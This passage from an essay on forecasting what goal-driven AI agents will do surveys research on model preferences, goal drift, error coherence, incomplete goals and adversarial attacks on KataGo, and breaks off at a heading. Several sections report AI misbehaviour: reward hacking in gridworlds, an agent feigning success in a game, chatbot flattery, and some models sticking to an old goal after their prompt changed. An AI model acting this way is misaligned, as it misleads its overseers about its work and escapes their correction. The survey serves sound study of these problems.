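Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. A good fit means one ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the model's choices.

The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so that no ranking is possible. If the models had chosen at random, a quarter of all triples would have been cycles, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were. The researchers also trained simple statistical readouts, called linear probes, to recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, which also worked better on larger models.

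A consistent ranking is useful to a forecaster only if the model acts on it. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so a forecaster who knew the ranking could make a useful guess but would often be wrong. The test also covered only what the models said they would do.

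"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life at about ten American ones, a ratio calculated from its forced choices. The result is hard to interpret because the model may deny valuing people differently by country if someone asks it outright. The forced choices may reveal a preference that doesn't show in its ordinary answers, or they may form a pattern that has no effect on anything else it does.

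Larger models also had preferences more similar to each other's, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, human writing may give a forecaster some of the help that Bostrom hoped a copied brain would provide. The way the models valued lives is a reason not to expect too much help.

### Do they try as hard as they can?

The usual way to find out whether a model pursues the goal in its prompt is to see how well it does, but this confuses goals with capability. A model may fail at a task it is fully pursuing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing each model with what it could have achieved:

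goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested on tasks with imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of about 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

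To measure a model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its real towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Most models scored below 1, the value for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of nearly equal height, it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Encouraging the models in the prompt to "really go for it" improved their results, but they still did worse than they were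 capable of.

A forecaster who knew both the goal and the model's abilities would have predicted better towers than the model built. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. As with the buttons, the behaviour of a model that stops measuring early doesn't show whether it is pursuing one goal half-heartedly or fully pursuing two goals, one of which isn't in the prompt.

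An observer can also wrongly conclude that an agent lacks a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. The paper combines tests of behaviour with probes of the agent's internal activity. The agent it tested coped well when its tasks changed but stayed equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

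### Do they keep to the goal?

The imaginary task of building a tower takes a few minutes, but developers increasingly use models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on their own. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would keep to its goal in a simulated job as a fund manager. They prompted it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news reports and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change.

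The researchers measured how much pressure reduced the share of the budget that each model put into stocks that suited its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a *drift score* of 0.2. Four models that were simply told their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift.

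In a harder test, the prompt told the model to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought more of the wrong stocks than it should have in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 quarters. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the two worst models, with a score above 0.9, when it was under pressure and had only a plain statement of its goal, to maximise profit. It seems that the wording of the prompt and the choice of goal can matter as much as the model.

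Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to qualities developers train into models, such as helpfulness. For example, an email explaining how the fund could help pensioners had more effect than a blunt demand. This suggests that the goal in the prompt was competing with something the models had learned earlier.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models through the same simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift under pressure. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and handed its job, with the record of everything it had done, to newer models, several of which continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the experiments in the simulation.

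In another of their tests, they rewrote the prompt after 15 quarters to change the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched. A forecaster who had read only the current prompt would have known the official goal and still made the wrong forecast for two of the models.

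### Are their errors systematic?

An agent that fails to do what people want may be pursuing some other goal, or it may not be consistently pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same squared error, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

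They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In all of them, the models' answers became less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same science question, the longer ones had more incoherent errors than the shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

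Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their measure supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because it is a ratio. If a better model cuts bias² from 50 to 4 and variance from 50 to 16, the incoherent share of its errors rises from 50% to 80%, even though its behaviour becomes much more predictable. They also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed training had aimed at the right objective. They acknowledge that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, errors from that objective could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

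Hägele and colleagues also offer a general reason to expect incoherence: systems that consistently pursue a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. Programs that can add are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, yet engineers write them easily. The rarity of consistent agents means that developers won't get one by accident, but they are trying hard to build one.

Correction can also reduce variance. On the science questions, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo its earlier actions.

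### Why the results seem to disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models sometimes make less coherent errors. Both findings can be right. A model can state a preference, such as whether it would choose a pet parrot over something else, in one short answer, and Hägele and colleagues also found that coherence improved with size on easy questions. The incoherence they reported was greatest when the models reasoned for a long time, and it concerned only the models' wrong answers.

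The goals in these experiments also came from different places. Mazeika et al. looked for preferences that models acquired in training, while Everitt et al. and Arike et al. tested goals they put in the prompt. The same agent could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a person can have firm, consistent opinions about 500 restaurants, do a mediocre job of booking one for his boss, and then go along with whatever his friends suggest.

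For the models in these studies, knowing the goal was most useful when the task was short, the instruction was explicit and nothing in the agent's history conflicted with it. Developers have since released stronger models. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that newer models resist direct pressure better, but they don't suggest that a forecaster can rely on the prompt alone.

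## How much of the future does a known goal reveal?

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants, and is sure that it will succeed, may still know very little about the world that results. In chess, knowing that Kasparov will win picks out one of three results, which gives about 1.6 bits of information if the three were equally likely. Recording where the two kings stand at the end takes almost 12 bits, since there are 3,612 legal ways to place them, and knowing the winner hardly narrows these down. Similarly, a passenger who knows that the car will reach the airport doesn't know whether it will get there with a scratched door.

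Everyone at DeepMind knew the exact goal of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. The goal was to win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, reprints an interview with David Silver, who helped build the program. Silver describes how, in 40 days of training, it rediscovered *joseki*, the corner patterns that Go players have refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. Nobody could have worked out the new patterns just from knowing that the program's goal was to win.

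Bostrom conceded about his track hypothesis that we might know the universe would be arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to compute what it would look like. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's forecast at length in his survey of what people can predict about AI, but he stops just before this caveat, which makes the forecast look more informative than it is.

In geometry, too, a goal can be easy to understand without helping much in picturing the result. One example is fitting eleven squares, each with sides of length 1, into the smallest possible larger square. The arrangement that has been the best known for decades has a side of about 3.88, with several of the squares tilted at about 40 degrees and odd gaps between them. Most people would guess a side of 4, because a square of side 3 holds nine and a square of side 4 holds sixteen.

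Bostrom also said that even someone who could describe the pleasure-filled universe in detail might have no idea what the experiences in it would feel like. He didn't think this limit would stop people from making useful predictions about how the universe's inhabitants behave.

### What the goal leaves out

The ten-option example can show what happens to things the agent doesn't care about. The agent still picks at random from the options that lead to A, but now each option may also lead to a second feature, B, which people value and the agent ignores. For example, A might be cheap electricity and B might be a river with fish in it.

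If B is independent of A and half of all options lead to B, the agent's choice leads to B half the time. The observer can be 99.9% sure the agent will achieve A, but he can predict B no better than if the agent had chosen at random, even if the agent has a thousand options.

Suppose instead that only 5% of the options that lead to A also lead to B, while 95% of the other options do. A random choice would still lead to B half the time. The informed agent ends up at B only 5% of the time when it gets what it wants, and 95% of the time when it doesn't. With *n* options, it fails to get A with probability m = (1/2)^n, so the chance of B is

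0.05 × (1 − m) + 0.95 × m = 0.05 + 0.9m

| Number of options | Chance of A | Chance of B if independent of A | Chance of B if it rarely goes with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 50% | 5.0% |

Knowing that an agent's goal is A may not help an observer predict what happens to B, which the goal omits. In other cases, it may let him conclude that B is almost certainly lost. If nearly all the options that lead to A also lead to B, he can conclude that B is almost safe. To find out which case he is in, he has to know how A and B are related in the world, and he can't learn that from the goal.

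The agent can miss B even when one of its options leads to both A and B. If A and B are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten options leads to both is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. But the agent reaches both only half the time, because it has no reason to prefer the options that also lead to B.

### When everything draws on the same supply

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why the options that serve an incomplete goal might so often be bad for everything else. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes that people care about, and people are better off when any of them rises. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the world reaches the limit, one attribute can rise only if another falls. People build a robot to improve the world, but the goal they give it mentions only J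 of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot keeps changing the world until that goal is satisfied as fully as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles under these conditions, every attribute the robot's goal doesn't mention ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal mentions, so it would not have stopped.

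Their example is a website that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four attributes at 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they tell the system to maximise those two.

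To put numbers on this, suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system takes equally from diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total by the system's goal | Total by the designers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
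| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers' total rises at first, because revenue and engagement had been neglected. It peaks at 20 and then falls below where it began, while the system's own score improves at every step. A designer who checked the site early would conclude that the goal was working well.

With a floor at zero, the damage stops at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an unmentioned attribute can fall much further. It assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for people. Then, for any level of human welfare, however low, the robot will end up at or below it if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any goal that leaves out at least one attribute. They also prove that if the assumption fails, some incomplete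 goals let the robot carry on forever without permanently driving welfare down.

The theorem depends heavily on the shared limit. Many things that people value compete for land, energy or attention, but some don't. For example, a system that maximises advertising revenue doesn't need to make anyone forget Pythagoras' theorem. The theorem also assumes that the robot can always satisfy its goal a little better until it reaches the limit, so it doesn't cover an agent that wants one park bench and stops after building it. Both assumptions seem reasonable for an agent that wants as much as possible of something made from matter and energy, so an observer who knows its goal can forecast that whatever the goal omits will do badly.

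### Goals that are almost right

A goal can include everything people care about but weight it wrongly. Suppose the website's goal covers all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as the other two. The system then settles at about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for the others. By the designers' values this totals 19, only 5% below the best possible result, whereas leaving out two attributes lowered the total by 29%. The loss is small because, when the limit is on the sum of the squares, each further point of revenue takes more from the other attributes than the last one did.

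Other small mistakes do far more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about goals that slightly reward something useful only as a means. In the example behind it, reaching the true goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn another. The flawed goal differs from the correct one only by also giving M/20 for each step the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way.

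Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the true goal once every 1,000 steps. Pursuing the true goal earns an average of about 1 per step, while sitting on the stepping stone earns 50 per step, so the agent stays on the stepping stone. An observer who knew the correct goal and assumed that a 5% error in one place wouldn't matter would have predicted a completely different future.

### Options that nobody thought of

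Even someone who knows the goal exactly has to guess which outcome satisfies it best, and they can only compare outcomes they think of. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers a list of options, sees that the best one by the proposed goal is also good for people, and concludes that an AI with that goal would be beneficial. But the AI searches a longer list, and if that list contains an option that scores higher by the goal and is much worse for people, the AI will choose it.

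The entry's example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should seek to keep improving how far it could compress the data from its senses. Science does this, because a law of physics summarises many observations in one line, and Schmidhuber thought that art did too. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypts a monotonous string of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. Until then, the string looks like random noise, which can't be compressed. The key lets the AI describe the whole string in a few words, which greatly improves compression, and the AI can then repeat the process with another string. Although the two men agreed on the goal and on what would count as success, Schmidhuber expected it to lead to art and science, while Yudkowsky expected it to lead to devices that emit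 encrypted strings.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, also thinks that for most goals people might write down, the best solution will be one of these overlooked options, at some extreme that looks strange to them. He imagines telling an AI to fill a cauldron, for which four buckets of water are enough. If its goal gives a higher score for more water, it floods the workshop. A programmer who foresees this might give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, so that extra water adds nothing. But the AI may then calculate that one careful filling has a 99.9% chance of working, and that a crowd of helpers refilling the cauldron over and over would raise this to 99.99%, so it floods the workshop anyway.

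Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a precise version of this for things that share a limited supply. Yudkowsky's broader claim is a hypothesis, and it applies mainly to agents that search widely for the highest score. An agent that could think of only three ways to fill a cauldron would probably choose an ordinary method, such as using a bucket.

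As the agent gets better at searching, the forecaster can be surer that it will satisfy its goal. But he should be less sure what satisfying the goal will look like, because the agent's best option is more likely to be one he never considered. By the reasoning behind Vinge's Principle, he could identify that option reliably only if he could search as well as the agent.

*varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that AIs will probably understand what people mean by a goal well before they are superintelligent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had allowed for an AI that understands its makers meant something else but pursues the goal they wrote because that is the goal it has. His answer is convincing for an AI whose goal is a formula, but less so for one that takes instructions in ordinary language. Such a system has to interpret "fill the cauldron" before it has a goal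 to pursue, and if it interprets the instruction well, that goal won't include causing a flood.

### The letter of the task

So far, AI systems that understand language still satisfy the letter of a task in ways its designers didn't intend. Dharna and colleagues found this in systems built on large models trained on internet data, and they argue that greater abilities can make it worse. In one of their 26 cases, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Most of the cases are first-hand accounts from researchers who worked on the systems, but they were chosen for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

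*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It uses gridworlds, small games played on a grid, in which the agent sees one score and a second, hidden score measures safety. These scores correspond to A and B in the ten-option example. Leading language models did well on the visible score and poorly on the hidden one, without any training on these games. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the game. The designers made the two scores conflict on purpose, so the results can't show how often this happens in everyday tasks.

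*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a more familiar case, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. A forecaster who knew that a chatbot aimed to please its users could correctly predict that they would be satisfied without knowing whether they had received good advice.

### When a coarse forecast is enough

People often plan successfully without being able to picture the result. The airport passenger can't say which door the car will stop at, but he only needs to know he'll arrive by four to book a flight. Someone who trusted a superintelligence's goal could likewise plan on things going well by certain standards, provided those standards include everything he cares about. A person who only wants a small box for his squares, for example, won't mind if they are oddly tilted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that if a goal completely represents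 what people want, a better optimiser will give them more of it.

The ten-option example supports this view, because greater capability can save B there only if the agent's goal includes B. In the harsh version, only 5% of the options that lead to A also lead to B. An agent that wanted both could find an option that leads to both only 22% of the time with ten options, but over 99% of the time with 200. An agent that wanted only A would still lose B 95% of the time with 200 options.

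A goal that specifies more features takes more capability to achieve. Suppose the features are independent and half of all options have each one. An agent with ten options then has a 99.9% chance that at least one has a given feature. For the same chance of finding a single option with four given features, it needs a little over 100 options, and for ten features it needs about 7,000. That may not be many for a superintelligence, but adding features to a goal makes success less certain for an agent of a given ability.

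Writing the goal is harder. Yudkowsky uses the term "full coverage" for an agent whose goal protects everything people care about, including what they would care about after more reflection. Such an agent, told to make people as safe as possible, wouldn't lock them up, because its goal would also give weight to their freedom. He thinks human values are too complicated to write down simply, and suggests instead building agents that don't push any solution to an extreme or agents that avoid having large effects. He regards both as open problems.

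Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to manage with an incomplete goal. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain measured by its goal is a real gain, but it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can watch the results and keep updating the goal so that it always includes the attributes where a little more of the shared supply would benefit them most. On the website, that would mean stepping in when all four attributes reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves the outcome if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people correct it, and doesn't obstruct the corrections. People who rely on it can't plan from the goal alone, because they also have to see the results in time to make corrections.

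How much a goal has to cover depends on what the agent can affect. A thermostat's goal can safely omit nearly everything people value except one temperature, because a heating switch can't affect the rest. An agent that could redirect rivers and redesign cities would need a goal that took account of both. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that people can't easily put a low limit on what an agent could achieve in a domain where it knows facts they don't. They would therefore have to write its goal without knowing everything it might be able to change.

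## When does the more capable agent fail to reach its goal?

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and exactly what would satisfy it, can forecast the result only if the agent succeeds. In the original ten-option example, it nearly always does. Some agents fail because they pursue their goals inconsistently, as language models sometimes do. But a program that plays every move to win, and is far better than any human, can also lose to an opponent that plays badly.

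### How a bad player beat KataGo

KataGo is a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary's neural network started with random settings, so it knew nothing about Go. It played many games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its first opponents were early versions of KataGo that played without looking ahead. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers gave it a later version, and eventually they let that version look further ahead.

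The adversary chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but couldn't see its internal settings. In effect, a very weak player was predicting a much stronger one by running a copy of it.

The first adversary won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the strict rules KataGo was using, territory with enemy stones in it doesn't count. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too and won on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

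The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
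| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

Human amateurs beat the adversary easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

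### Repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the old adversary almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

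In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained attackers against each defence and let the defending program examine 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn | 42% |
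| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks more difficult. One attacker beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when the defender examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little computation. But the programs didn't learn a general defence. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender, yet a program that had learned to stop one version would lose to the next.

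### What a rating leaves out

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because the formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score above half, so each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Someone who rated the adversary on its games against amateurs would have given it almost no chance against KataGo.

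KataGo's rating was still a good guide to how it would do against the kinds of opponents it had earned the rating against. "The stronger player will win" is a safe forecast for those games, but a much less safe one when the opponent has searched for a flaw, because the rating measures how well a player usually does and the opponent is looking for that player's worst case. As an extreme possibility, apriiori mentions that someone could memorise a sequence of moves that beats a particular chess engine, provided the engine always replies to the same moves in the same way.

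The attackers had very favourable conditions. They could play KataGo as often as they liked and lose without consequences, and it didn't learn from its defeats during their training. People in conflict with a superhuman AI might get only one attempt. Its developers could practise against copies of it beforehand, but they would have to find the flaw in time, and the original might have changed by then. The KataGo results are therefore a good reason to be less certain that a superhuman agent will succeed, but they don't justify counting on beating it.

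### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Go players even out a game by giving the weaker side extra stones. Chess players do it by removing some of the stronger side's pieces, which is called giving odds. Special versions of Leela, the neural-network chess engine, had played over a million odds games online by December 2025. This table shows some results against strong players. "3 + 2" means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Leela always played quickly.

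| Date | Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Opponent's time | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 + 2 | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 + 2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 + 30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 + 2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| March 2025 | Queen | Nikita Petrov | 1 + 0 | 15–18 |
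| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 2–14 |
| Summer 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 + 30 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 + 1 | 20–14 |

All the named players are grandmasters. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, wrote in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost. Nakamura had planned to play three games at knight odds but kept going in the hope of a second win. He still did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, according to Kaufman in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Nakamura also lost at rook odds, despite having the first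 move in eight of the 14 games, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

More thinking time helps a strong human player a great deal, though a beginner would lose with or without it. Benjamin, rated over 200 points below Liang, won his match with an hour on the clock for each game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report on the November games, estimates that strong players facing rook odds perform about 600 Elo points better at 90 + 30 than at 3 + 2. By its estimates, a player rated about 2400 would score evenly at 90 + 30 when Leela starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would score evenly when Leela starts without a knight.

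According to the report, the answer to whether a master with an extra rook could beat a superhuman engine at slow chess was for decades "an obvious 'yes.'" In Jerusalem, where prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, humans won only five of the 31 games at rook odds. Every winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%.

General chess strength only partly explains Leela's results at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, the developers replaced a strong general network with one trained specifically for playing at odds, and the human score fell from 70% to 32%. A player who starts a knight down should lose to perfect play whatever she does, so she needs the move most likely to make her actual opponent go wrong, rather than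 the move that would be best against a perfect one. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves, even if this means giving away more pawns.

The online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people who keep winning move on to harder odds while people who keep losing stay, and that many copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse than usual. The March 2025 result comes from one-minute games, in which Petrov also had the first move, as Kaufman (2025) discusses in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The 2026 challenge offered $300 to the first player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong did so, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

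Skill made up for a surprising number of missing pieces, but forecasting these games would still require knowing the handicap, the time limit and which network Leela was using, as well as who was stronger at ordinary chess.

### Twelve bounces

In chess, skill can make up for missing pieces because a position offers many ways to set problems for an opponent. In some other tasks, extra skill makes little difference. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He imagined a simplified pinball machine with three round discs at the corners of a triangle. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

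Each disc has radius R, and the gap between any two is L. Suppose that two balls approach a disc on parallel paths that are a tiny distance *db* apart. The calculation follows them to the next disc:

1. A ball that is off-centre by a distance b strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
2. The two balls therefore strike at angles that differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least db / R.
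3. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that are 2dθ apart in angle.
4. By the time they have travelled a distance L, they are about 2L × dθ apart, which is at least (2L / R) × db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the player's aim is off by the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the centre may miss the disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more accurately than this, so no player, however intelligent, can plan a longer run.

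Long before that limit, better aim helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom is a million times more precise, but adds fewer than nine more bounces.

However, people do get good at real pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it, avoiding the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. They can correct a small error before it grows. The limit he calculated therefore applies to an agent that has to plan everything in advance, or whose goal depends on the chaotic part. A superhuman forecaster couldn't tell a farmer how much rain will fall on a particular day next year, but it could advise him to build a reservoir.

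### When few options work

Suppose each option in the ten-option example has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to A, instead of 1 in 2. The agent can still see which options work, but usually none of them do. It reaches A with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

| Number of options | Random agent reaches A | Informed agent reaches A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
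| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% |

With ten options, the informed agent succeeds ten times as often as the random one but still fails 99 times in 100. An observer who knew the agent's goal and knew that it was perfectly informed should predict that it will fail, but should predict success if it had 10,000 options. The observer therefore needs to know how many options the agent has, and a cleverer agent may see options that the observer doesn't.

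The more capable agent can also fail because it can't predict the results of its options. If the results of all ten options depended on the thirteenth bounce of a pinball, the agent couldn't tell which ones led to A any better than the observer could. If each had a one-in-two chance of leading to A, the agent would reach A half the time, and extra options wouldn't help.

### Two strong agents who want opposite things

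A forecast based on goals also fails when another agent of equal ability wants the opposite. The Chess Programming Wiki records two 100-game matches between Leela and Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship. Stockfish won the first, which ended in February 2019, by 50½ to 49½. Leela won the second in May by 53½ to 46½. Spectators knew that both programs were trying to win and were far stronger than any human, but they could not predict the winner from that. The Elo formula predicts an even score between equal players, whether they are superhuman engines or beginners.

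Suppose that, in the ten-option example, one agent wants A, another wants to avoid it, and the observer thinks the first has a 70% chance of being the one who chooses. He should give A a probability of 69.96%, the same as if there were a single agent and he were 70% sure it wanted A, because doubt about who will prevail limits a forecast exactly as doubt about the goal does.

The spectators could still have predicted that a single game would end in a draw, and they would usually have been right. Of the 100 games in the first match, 81 were draws, as were 79 in the second. A draw was therefore the most predictable result, even though neither program was aiming for one. Likewise, in a world with several powerful agents, a stalemate or a compromise might be easier to predict than a victory by any one of them.

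### Is the real world like chess?

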